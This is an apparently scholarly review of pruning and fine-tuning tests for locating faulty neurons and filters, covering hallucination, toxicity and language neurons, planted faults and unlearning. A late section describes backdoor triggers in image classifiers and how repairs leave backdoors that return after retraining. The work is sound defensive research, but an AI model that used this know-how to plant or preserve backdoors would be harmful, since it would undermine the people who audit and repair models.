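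The suppression check tested Gemma on 500 questions that weren't used to select the nine trivia neurons, with five random seeds. Setting those neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 0.482, a drop of 1.4 points, or 58% as much. The difference between the two drops is 1 percentage point, or five questions in 500.

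Cavus and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but it comes from comparing the suppressed model with the intact one, so it doesn't apply to that difference. They used McNemar's test, which checks whether, among the questions whose outcome changed, significantly more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. To test whether the named neurons matter more than random ones, they would have to compare the model with the named neurons suppressed to the model with random neurons suppressed.

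The results for MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, give more reason for caution. Suppressing its seven named neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 0.486 to 0.477, but suppressing a random set raised it to 0.504, a change twice as large. The drop of 0.9 percentage points is therefore hard to attribute to anything special about the named neurons.

The direction of the effect is also unexpected, because both models became less accurate after losing neurons thought to cause their hallucinations. More refusals could explain the drop, since the scoring rule used to select the neurons counts refusals as wrong. However, doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy in both models, as would be expected if any disturbance did a little harm.

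Cavus and colleagues say that their findings "refine rather than refute" the original claims. They think the neurons detect hallucination, and that suppressing them has a significant effect that suppressing random neurons doesn't reproduce, but that other neurons would work too. Their evidence that the neurons detect hallucination and aren't unique is good. Their claim about suppression is stronger than their figures justify, given how much of the drop suppressing random neurons produced in Gemma and how much it changed accuracy in MedGemma.

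They acknowledge they didn't check whether suppression damaged the models' general abilities. They also propose a harder comparison for future work, suppressing neurons that correlate strongly with the ones the classifier named. If this had the same effect, the effect would belong to the whole correlated group and not specifically to the named neurons.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* found an even smaller effect in three other models. Zeroing the identified neurons changed the hallucination rate by 0.0019, which was not significant, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the neurons are reliable markers of hallucination but do not control it, at least when so few are selected.

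### What to report

A report of either test should state at least:

- the number of components changed, and how many the model has in total
- the layers they are in, and whether the comparison sets have the same number in each layer
- the replacement value for pruning, or the number and length of the steps for fine-tuning
- the number of random sets, and any other properties that the analyst matched
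- the number of errors corrected and the number introduced, for the named set and for every comparison set

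## Reading the two results together

Running both tests on the same components gives one of four outcomes. In the table, a test is positive if changing the named components improves the answer more than changing matched controls does.

| Outcome | What it supports | What else could produce it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | Contribution and leverage | The components are sound but strongly affect this input, and the fault is elsewhere | Measure what both changes do to correct cases, and try rival sets |
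| Only pruning positive | Contribution | Zero happens to be a helpful value | Use realistic replacement values, and try longer training steps |
| Only fine-tuning positive | Leverage | Other components would work as well after training | Prune correlated components too, and check the correction on new cases |
| Neither positive | Neither claim, for this set and these settings | The set is too small, the step is too short, or other components compensate | Try larger sets and longer steps before rejecting the diagnosis |

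Pruning and fine-tuning can both give positive results on average even if few individual errors respond to both. In Wang and Sato's ImageNet experiments, pruning corrected at most 12% of the misclassified images and fine-tuning 25 filters corrected about half, so at most 12% could have been corrected by both. Only fine-tuning worked for at least 38% of the images, and neither worked for at least another 38%. An analyst who wants to explain the error on the shark photograph therefore needs both results for that photograph.

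The toy model of contribution and leverage also helps explain why the two tests can disagree. In it, component A would do better in the pruning test and component B in the fine-tuning test.

Hase and colleagues' experiments on facts resemble the "only fine-tuning" outcome, with causal tracing in place of pruning. Tracing restored several layers at once, while most edits changed only one. This difference doesn't seem to explain why the tracing and editing results disagree, since they agreed no better when the edits changed five layers.

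### Agreement on the wrong unit

A small example shows why two positive results don't prove a defect. Suppose a classifier tells great white sharks from killer whales using two units, A and B. It multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds the products to get a margin. It answers "great white shark" if the margin is above zero and "killer whale" if it is below zero.

On the shark photograph, A has an activation of 2 and a weight of −1, while B has an activation of 1 and a weight of 4. The margin is −2 + 4 = 2, so the answer is right. Damaging the network by changing B's weight from 4 to 1 lowers the margin to −2 + 1 = −1, and the classifier then misclassifies the shark as a whale.

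An analyst who doesn't know about the damage runs both tests. Pruning A gives a margin of 1 and corrects the error, while pruning B gives −2 and makes it worse. In the fine-tuning test, raising A's weight by just over 0.5 corrects the label, but B's weight has to rise by just over 1. Raising A's weight by 0.6 makes the margin 0.2, while the same change to B makes it −0.4. Both tests point to A, although B is the defective unit.

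More careful controls wouldn't help, because A does have the larger effect in both tests. B pushes too weakly towards the right answer, and pruning can't reveal this fault because removing a weak push in the right direction only makes the error worse. Fine-tuning B can correct the error, but only with a longer step, because B receives the weaker signal. If the analyst tested B alone with a long enough step, the outcome would be "only fine-tuning positive". A component that is faulty because it does too little may therefore look much like a sound component that is easy to train.

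### Checking the correct cases

The analyst can learn more from a photograph that the network labels correctly. Suppose a picture of a killer whale gives A an activation of 2 and B an activation of 0. The margin is −2 before and after the damage, so the damaged network still labels it correctly.

| Change to the damaged network | Margin on the shark | Margin on the whale |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 (wrong) | −2 (right) |
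| Prune A | 1 (right) | 0 (tie) |
| Prune B | −2 (wrong) | −2 (right) |
| Raise A's weight by just over 0.5 | just over 0 (right) | about −1 (right) |
| Raise B's weight by just over 1 | just over 0 (right) | −2 (right) |
| Restore B's weight to 4 | 2 (right) | −2 (right) |

Pruning A corrects the shark's label but leaves the whale without a clear classification. Fine-tuning A keeps the whale's label correct but halves its margin. Restoring B corrects the shark's label without changing the whale's classification. The harm to the whale's classification suggests that A was useful, which counts against calling it defective.

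The fine-tuning result also shows why the analyst should record margins or confidences as well as labels. If A's weight rises further, to −0.25, the two weights are −0.25 and 1, the same ratio as the original −1 and 4. The classifier then gives every photograph the same label as the undamaged network would, with margins a quarter of their original size. Changing A would fully repair the labels, but the diagnosis would still be wrong. Such an exact match is unlikely in a network with thousands of filters, but a change could easily come close on the images an analyst tests.

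A lack of side effects is weaker evidence than their presence. B had none on the whale photograph because its activation there was zero, and the same would be true of any other unit inactive on that photograph. The correct cases should therefore include some on which the named components are active.

The analyst should also change the components identified for the error and run the model on cases it originally got right. When Levin and colleagues pruned filters on correctly classified images, they used the filters that ranked highest for those images, so their result doesn't show whether the filters identified for a particular mistake are also needed for correct classifications. To find out, one would prune the filters identified for the shark photograph and run the network on sharks and whales it had classified correctly.

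### Toxicity neurons

Some neurons in language models promote insults and swear words. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a training method that raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and it can make a model less toxic. Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed that it does this mainly by turning down the most toxic neurons. If so, switching those neurons off should have much the same effect as DPO.

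Yang, Sondej and colleagues (*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, 2024) tested this in GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They trained a simple classifier on labelled comments to find a "toxic direction" in the model's internal signal, and ranked neurons by how closely their outgoing weights matched it. They then changed the top-ranked neurons and scored the model's continuations of 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. They measured side effects by the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

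| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Zero the top 100 toxic neurons | 0.403 | 22.0 |
| Zero the top 1,000 | 0.436 | 27.3 |
| Zero the top 200 with positive activations | 0.366 | 21.8 |
| Zero the top 2,000 with positive activations | 0.319 | 29.1 |
| Set toxic neurons that DPO turned down to their levels after DPO | 0.335 | 21.7 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

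The best ablation achieved 55% of DPO's reduction in toxicity but raised perplexity considerably. Setting the toxic neurons' activations to their values after DPO achieved 48% without that increase. The second result is better evidence that the neurons contribute to toxicity, because the replacement values are ones that a working model produces.

Zeroing 1,000 toxic neurons worked less well than zeroing 100, because many of the neurons had small negative activations. A neuron whose outgoing weights promote toxic words suppresses those words when its activation is negative, so setting it to zero removes the suppression. Excluding such neurons made ablation much more effective, which shows why a ranking for pruning needs to account for the sign of each neuron's activation.

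Yang and colleagues also estimated how much each neuron's change under DPO moved the model along the toxic direction. Turning down toxic neurons accounted for 31.8% of the total movement away from toxicity. The rest came from toxic neurons whose activations became more negative, and from neurons with outgoing weights that oppose toxicity. That total was 48.0 on their scale, but harmful changes in other neurons cancelled all but 7.2 of it. Turning down toxic neurons contributed about 15, more than twice the net effect, so it makes little sense to ask what fraction of the final improvement it caused.

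Lee and colleagues supported their explanation by multiplying the incoming weights of seven toxic neurons by ten in the model trained with DPO. This raised its toxicity to 0.458, about what it was before DPO. Yang and colleagues object that this amplifies the neurons far beyond their original levels. The experiment shows that a large change to a few neurons can make the model toxic again, but not that DPO made it safer by turning those neurons down.

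Lee then joined the team for a later version, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025), which also covers three larger models. The team changed the activations of all the groups of neurons that had reduced toxicity, and matched or exceeded DPO's effect. Small adjustments to about 55% of the neurons, chosen without looking at the model trained with DPO, reduced toxicity more than DPO did. Perplexity hardly changed, although the text matched reference sentences slightly less well.

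This case supports the contribution claim, at least for toxic neurons with positive activations. The amplification experiment supports the leverage claim, but only for a very large change. The results contradict the uniqueness claim, since changing other neurons also reduced toxicity. They don't suggest a defect, because a neuron that promotes swear words may be an ordinary result of training on text that contains them.

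DPO trained the whole model, so the two results aren't quite tests of the same neurons. A proper fine-tuning test would apply DPO to only the toxic neurons and, in a separate run, to the same number of other neurons in the same layers. The ablations would also be more convincing if they were compared with ablations of random neurons.

### Language neurons

Neurons that are active mainly in one language provide a clearer case of the tests disagreeing. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero on text in each language. They scaled these frequencies to add up to one and computed their entropy:

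$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the scaled frequency for language $k$. A neuron equally active in seven languages has an entropy of 1.95, and one active in only one language has an entropy of zero. Tang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that were rarely active in any language.

Zeroing these neurons had a large and fairly specific effect on Llama-2-70B. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the model's answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the score for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46 but barely changed the score for Vietnamese. Zeroing random neurons lowered the Chinese score only to 4.18. The effect was less specific for related languages. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the score for French to 2.57, almost as far as zeroing the French neurons did (2.50).

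*How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports positive results from both tests. Zeroing about 0.13% of the neurons in Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, reduced its average summarisation score in four languages from 26.6 to 0.37, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. Fine-tuning the language neurons on 400 documents improved performance by an average of 3.6% in widely used languages and 2.3% in less common ones. However, Zhao and colleagues had selected neurons by how much zeroing each one changed its layer's output, so pruning them was already likely to have a large effect.

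Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, asked whether fine-tuning such neurons would help a model apply what it learned in English to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on English examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then tested it in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. Accuracy was 80.5%, 75.0% and 70.0% when they did not tune any language neurons, and 80.1%, 74.9% and 69.8% when they also tuned the neurons for the language being tested. Tuning ten random neurons per layer instead gave nearly identical results.

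Zeroing the language neurons made the models worse at predicting text. In a separate question-answering task, it lowered Llama's share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 33% in Chinese and from 38% to 23% in Hindi. Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing doesn't significantly reduce task performance, which fits their sentence task but not these figures. They also used a second method to find a largely different set of neurons, and zeroing those in Llama caused almost no loss on the same questions.

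The failure to improve transfer is weaker evidence against leverage than it looks. The training examples were in English, but the method selects Hindi neurons partly because they are less active in English than in Hindi. An inactive neuron's outgoing weights receive little or no gradient, so the English examples may hardly have changed them. The learning rate was also very low (one millionth), and the attention layers and the final classifier were trained at the same time. No choice of neurons changed the score much, so the experiment couldn't show whether one choice was better than another.

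Another possibility is that transfer depends on other neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that move a model's internal signal between language-specific representations and a shared one. Many of them aren't specific to any language, so a search for language-specific neurons would miss them.

Training on text in the target language gave a different result. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues, 2025) selected neurons by the same entropy measure and trained their weights directly, on up to 100 million tokens per language. It compared this with training the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives average scores over 12 languages for Llama-3.1-8B, with the four translation scores combined into one.

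| Task | Before tuning | Random neurons tuned | Language neurons tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 18.3 | 22.1 | 22.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 66.5 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| Topic classification | 40.9 | 34.1 | 44.9 |
| General abilities | 63.1 | 58.8 | 63.0 |

The choice of neurons seems to have made little difference to translation, since tuning random ones produced over 90% of the gain, but it did affect other abilities. Tuning random neurons damaged comprehension, classification and general abilities, while tuning language neurons left general abilities intact and improved classification.

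This is the kind of difference the whale photograph revealed in the two-unit example, and it has the same limitation. Changing the language neurons may do less harm because they are less active on the general tests. They are also mostly in the upper layers, whereas Gurgurov and colleagues drew the random neurons evenly from all layers. Changes to upper layers may do less damage. A comparison with random neurons from the same layers, with similar activity on the general tests, would help settle this.

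These experiments support the view that language neurons contribute to a model's use of a language. Gurgurov and colleagues' results also suggest that these neurons give leverage over performance in that language, but Mondal and colleagues found no leverage over transfer from English. The overlap between French and Spanish neurons and the success of random neurons at translation are both evidence that the language neurons are not unique. Neither study gives evidence that the neurons are defective. A model that is poor at Maltese was probably trained on too little Maltese, in which case it has no correct weights to restore.

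## Testing the tests on faults planted on purpose

In the two-unit example, both tests pointed to the wrong unit, and we could see the mistake only because we knew which weight had changed. Nobody knows that for an ordinary ResNet-50. An analyst can check one identification method against another, but parameter saliency and peaks over threshold both start from the same gradients, so they could easily agree on the wrong filter. *LACUNA*, the testbed that fixes in advance where a model stores its facts, calls this kind of check circular.

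Researchers can plant information or a fault in weights they choose beforehand. They can then check whether a method finds those weights and whether a test gives the right result for them.

### Sentences trained into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. Their language models had learned only from older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and proceeded as follows:

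1. Choose 1% or 0.1% of the neurons at random, across all layers.
2. Train only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model has memorised the sentence.
3. Have an identification method name the same share of neurons in each layer, or a somewhat larger share.
4. Count how many of the planted neurons it named.

All other weights stay frozen, so resetting the trained ones restores the original model, which was never trained on the sentence. The chosen neurons as a group are therefore the right answer, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some may contribute nothing.

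They compared five methods. "Activations" scores a neuron by the size of its output and outgoing weights. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the neurons' outputs rise from zero to their actual values. A third method zeroes one neuron at a time and records how much worse the model predicts the sentence. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on making networks smaller. They train a mask over all the neurons together to find a small set that can still produce the sentence. Hard Concrete also pushes each mask value towards fully on or fully off.

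This first benchmark scores the methods against a known answer. The second is a pruning test on text that the models had memorised in ordinary training, such as quotations, poems and software licences. Chang and colleagues zeroed the neurons that a method selected for one text, then measured how many of that text's tokens the model could no longer predict. They also measured the loss on the other memorised texts. The table gives both results, in per cent, for GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) when each method selects 0.1% of the neurons per layer.

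| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the chosen text | Accuracy lost on other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5 | 34.6 | 2.4 |
| Slimming | 35.4 | 30.5 | 3.5 |
| Zeroing one neuron at a time | 14.3 | 29.8 | 3.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8 | 25.8 | 2.2 |
| Activations | 7.5 | 14.8 | 3.0 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The five methods ranked in the same order in the pruning test as they did by the number of planted neurons they found. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120. This is good evidence that pruning tests can show which identification methods are better, at least for memorised text and with the same number of neurons from every layer.

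The agreement is weaker in other models. In the largest, Pythia-6.9B, "activations" found more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients did (34.0% against 29.3%) but did worse in the pruning test (11.5% against 16.9%). The only result that held in every model was the lead of the two mask-training methods over the others. A pruning test may therefore be reliable for detecting large differences between methods but not small ones.

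Zeroing neurons individually is a weak way to find planted information. About 307 of GPT2-XL's 307,200 of these neurons held each sentence, and this method found about 44 of them, which is far better than chance but only one in seven. It also came third in the pruning test, although it ranks neurons by the effect that the test measures. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effects of removing single neurons don't reliably predict the effect of removing many together. They think the mask-training methods do better because they consider many neurons at once.

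Selecting more neurons made the results less specific. In Pythia-6.9B, raising the share selected by Hard Concrete from 0.1% to 0.5% nearly doubled the loss on the chosen text, from 29.2% to 57.7%, but nearly quadrupled the loss on other texts, from 3.8% to 14.7%. In GPT2-XL, much of the damage was to related texts. Removing the neurons for one postal address made the model forget other addresses, and there was similar interference among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods may have failed to separate these texts, or the model may use the same neurons for several of them.

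Chang and colleagues chose zeroing over editing because, they argue, switching neurons off removes a memory only if they are the right neurons, whereas training can succeed even when applied in the wrong place, as Hase and colleagues had found for facts. This is a good reason to trust pruning more than fine-tuning for claims about location, but only if the damage is specific to the chosen text. The losses on other texts therefore matter as much as the loss on that one.

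### Personal data in known weights

Matteo Boglioni, Thibault Rousset and colleagues built *LACUNA* to find out whether methods for removing information from a language model change the weights that hold it. They took profiles of 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups. Each group had its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. (The weights of the last two layers, among others, were not eligible.)

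They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Text about a group's people updated only that group's weights, while ordinary text updated all the weights. Both models learned many of the details and kept nearly all their general ability. The 5% was close to the minimum, since neither model memorised the details to a usable degree with 1% or 2%.

Boglioni and colleagues next tried to make the models forget one kind of detail for people in three of the groups, while still answering questions about the others. They tested three existing methods. SimNPO trains the model away from the unwanted answers and may change any weight, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex first select the parts of the model to change. For comparison, they built an "oracle" that is given the location of the unwanted data and can change only the weights there. It simply trains those weights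 to make the unwanted answers less likely and the wanted ones more likely.

To measure how well each method targeted the right weights, they scored every weight by how it changed. The location score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set scores higher than a randomly chosen weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several ways of scoring a change and used the one most favourable to each method. The table shows the results for email addresses.

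| Measure | SimNPO, 1B | Oracle, 1B | SimNPO, 7B | Oracle, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted answers: tokens still correct (%) | 17.7 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Wanted answers: tokens still correct (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| General knowledge: change in score | −1.8 | −1.2 | −28.8 | −1.5 |
| Easy science questions: change in score | −18 | +2 | −20 | −2 |
| Location score | 0.515 | 0.915 | 0.512 | 0.911 |

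SimNPO removed most of the unwanted answers and kept all the wanted ones, almost matching the oracle. For phone numbers, it removed more than the oracle did in both models. But SimNPO's location scores were barely above chance for every kind of detail, between 0.512 and 0.516. AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.500 or 0.501, although both choose where to intervene. The oracle probably scores below 1 because some of the weights it was allowed to change stayed the same.

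SimNPO's results look much worse on questions unrelated to the invented people. It lowered the 7B model's score on the general knowledge test by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5. An analyst who checked only the answers to be removed and the answers to be kept would have missed this drop.

Boglioni and colleagues also trained the repaired models on data about other invented people, then checked whether the removed details came back. Many did after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, and some did after SimNPO. The oracle's repairs were the most resistant for email addresses, but SimNPO's were just as resistant for phone numbers and driver's licences, and the 7B model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex. The larger model leaked much less than the smaller one, which might mean only that the check was too weak for it.

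The main lesson for the fine-tuning test is that a corrected output doesn't show that anyone changed the responsible weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues' comparison of right and random weights had already suggested this. Unlike someone using SimNPO, an analyst running the fine-tuning test knows which weights changed, but not whether they were the responsible ones.

Knowing the location seemed to help, since the oracle removed information thoroughly with little damage and, for email addresses, its repair was the most lasting. It is less clear how much of this came from the location, because the oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO. The cleanest comparison would apply the oracle's objective to an equally large set of random weights. Qian and colleagues found that random choice did badly on *LACUNA*, which also suggests that the location matters there.

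### Backdoors in image classifiers

For image classifiers, the closest thing to a large literature on planted faults is the work on backdoors. Someone trains a network to make a particular mistake whenever a trigger is present, such as labelling anyone who wears a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. Without the trigger, the network works normally. An analyst knows the error and the right answer, but training has spread the behaviour over weights that nobody chose. A backdoor can therefore show whether an intervention removes a planted error, but not whether a ranking of neurons or filters has located it.

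When a trigger is planted, we know which pixels cause the error, but not which filters do. *SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) used planted triggers to check explanations that highlight parts of a picture. When a heart emoji makes the network label a fox as a goose, a good explanation should highlight the emoji.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tried pruning and fine-tuning on three backdoored networks, which recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. For pruning, they removed filters from the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on normal inputs, until accuracy on normal inputs fell by about 4 percentage points. For fine-tuning, they trained the network further on normal inputs. Fine-pruning is pruning followed by fine-tuning. The table gives the backdoor's success rate in per cent. For traffic signs, this is the proportion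 of normal accuracy lost when the trigger is present.

| Network | No repair | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | 77 | 44 | 13 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 99 | 92 | 35 | 29 |

Pruning and fine-tuning gave similar results on the faces but very different results on the traffic signs. Liu and colleagues explain that the filters behind the backdoor are inactive on normal inputs, so they receive almost no gradient and fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. The same could happen in any fine-tuning test whose training examples don't activate the faulty filters. The one-step test avoids this by using the misclassified image. But if the explanation also holds for the faces, fine-tuning must have removed that backdoor by changing other weights, which is another case of leverage.

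The pruning result is also less precise than it looks. The backdoors collapsed only after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the filters in the layer, and many of the removed filters did nothing for either kind of input. This shows that the filters that mattered were somewhere in a large set, which is a much weaker finding than identifying twenty specific filters.

They then made versions of the three networks in which normal recognition and the backdoor used the same filters. Pruning now failed, and in the face network, accuracy on normal inputs fell below 23% before the backdoor weakened. Fine-tuning should have worked better than on the original networks, because normal inputs now activated the relevant filters. It did for traffic signs, where it cut the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 42%, but for spoken digits it worked slightly less well. Whether pruning can repair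 an error therefore depends on whether the network also needs the filters that cause it for normal recognition, which an analyst usually can't know in advance.

*TARE* (2026) suggests that such results also depend on details of the experiment. The same kind of fine-tuning left an average backdoor success rate of 1.5% on networks from a standard benchmark and 36.9% on the researchers' own networks. Fine-pruning of the last convolutional layer never reduced the rate to 5% when the defender had only realistic information. *TARE* also confirms the earlier worry about batch normalisation. After the researchers zeroed the weights of some filters, those filters' normalised outputs still averaged 0.331.

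### Whether the error comes back

An error can disappear from a network's outputs while most of what produces it stays in the network. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for this by briefly retraining repaired image classifiers on data that included a few pictures with the trigger. A network that had fully lost the backdoor should learn it no faster than one that never had it.

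All the standard repair methods they tested failed. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate returned to about 82% on average in networks repaired with a leading pruning method and about 85% in those repaired with a leading fine-tuning method. The rate stayed low in clean networks given the same retraining and in networks repaired with the actual trigger pictures and their correct labels. This last repair resembles the fine-tuning test, which also trains on the real mistake with the right label, but it used many pictures and could change the whole network. The effect of a single step on 25 filters may not last as well.

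Min and colleagues found that the lasting repair had moved the weights further from the backdoored network, in the direction that mattered for the backdoor. They designed a method, PAM, to make other repairs move the weights in the same way. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that most repair methods still failed this kind of check. PAM passed for some backdoors but not others. With the method the paper proposes, the backdoor's success rate after retraining was about 12% on average.

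An analyst could check a fine-tuning result this way by training the corrected network further on unrelated pictures and seeing how soon the mistake returns. If it returns quickly, that would suggest the update had only offset the error without removing its cause. A slow return is harder to interpret, because an offset can also be stable.

### Wrong labels confined to chosen channels

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) came closest to planting a fault in known filters, in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They gave 10% of the training pictures wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. In each layer of a small ResNet, they kept some channels active throughout training and activated each of the others only for its own random share of the pictures. The network learned general features in the first group and stored most of the wrong labels in the second. They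 then zeroed the second group and measured accuracy in per cent, counting an answer for a mislabelled picture as correct if it matched the wrong label from training.

| Dataset | Mislabelled pictures: before / after | Correctly labelled pictures: before / after | New pictures: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 / 3.1 | 99.9 / 90.8 | 79.3 / 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 / 0.1 | 100 / 99.2 | 99.0 / 99.3 |
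| SVHN | 99.6 / 1.4 | 99.9 / 95.8 | 89.5 / 89.6 |

Here pruning correctly identifies the cause of the errors. Zeroing the channels that hold the wrong labels erases nearly all of those labels from the network, does limited harm to its accuracy on correctly labelled pictures and slightly improves its accuracy on new ones. Many of the correctly labelled pictures it then got wrong were ambiguous or unusual, so the network had probably memorised those as well.

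This was an easy case for pruning, though. Throughout training, most of the second group was switched off for any given picture, so those channels were usually zero anyway. The group was also large, with at least 60% of the channels in each layer for CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues also knew which channels to zero, and they didn't test whether a ranking could find them or whether fine-tuning them would correct the labels.

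They also studied networks that had learned wrong labels through ordinary training. They searched for channels whose removal would change the network's answer on one picture but preserve its answers on others, and zeroed them one after another. Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. A few filters could therefore plausibly account for some errors. But the search chose channels for their effect on the answer, so changing it doesn't independently confirm that the error is located in those channels.

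In a further experiment, Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its state before training, then retrained it using only correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, the network again gave the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, although the layer had not been trained on them since the reset. The other layers evidently held enough information to reproduce the mistakes.

### The missing experiment for filters

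There appears to be no published experiment that plants a fault in chosen filters of an image classifier, ranks the filters, and runs both the pruning and fine-tuning tests. The evidence that the tests work on filters is therefore mostly indirect, and the findings from the language-model experiments apply only partly to image classifiers.

One obstacle is that *LACUNA*'s planted weights are scattered individually. If someone chose 5% of the weights in ResNet-50 the same way, every filter with 576 weights would contain about 29 of them, so no ranking of whole filters could separate the responsible ones from the rest. Boglioni and colleagues also planted the data in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised it about as well, so a version with whole filters should be possible.

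Planted information may also be stored differently from what a network learns by itself. Chang and colleagues forced each sentence into randomly chosen neurons, training until the model had nearly memorised it. A naturally learned error might be more spread out, or might share filters with useful abilities, so methods that find planted information could miss it. Natural errors could instead be easier to find, since an ordinary network may put related information in filters that are more recognisable than a random selection.

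Even when we know where a fault was planted, that location may not be the only correct answer. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) evaluates tools for locating real and deliberately planted faults in the programs that build and train networks. The best tool found 31% of what it should have on average when judged against one known fix per fault. The best figure rose to 61% when the researchers also counted other changes that improved the network at least as much. These faults are in code and settings, not in trained weights, but the same problem would arise with filters. A method that misses the planted filters may still have found a good repair in filters that didn't cause the errors.

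An experiment on filters could distinguish between those claims. A researcher could start with a ResNet-50 that correctly labels a set of photographs showing great white sharks with boats, then choose 25 filters from several layers and train only those until the network labels these sharks as killer whales while its other predictions stay the same. Batch normalisation and all the other weights would stay frozen, so the changes to the 25 filters would be the defect, and restoring those filters would bring back the original network exactly.

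A second researcher, who doesn't know which filters changed, would then rank the filters using shark photographs that played no part in the damage. The ranking's score would be the number of planted filters in its top 25. The planted filters, the top-ranked filters and matched controls would then be pruned and, separately, fine-tuned. If the top-ranked filters passed both tests but included few of the planted ones, the tests couldn't be used to identify defective filters. If the planted filters failed the pruning test, zeroing filters would be missing real faults.

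The experiment should include more than one kind of damage. Pruning should work well on filters trained to push towards "killer whale", because removing them removes the push. In other copies of the network, the researcher could instead weaken filters that the network needs to recognise sharks. Pruning should miss these filters, as it missed unit B, and the researcher could measure how often fine-tuning still finds them.
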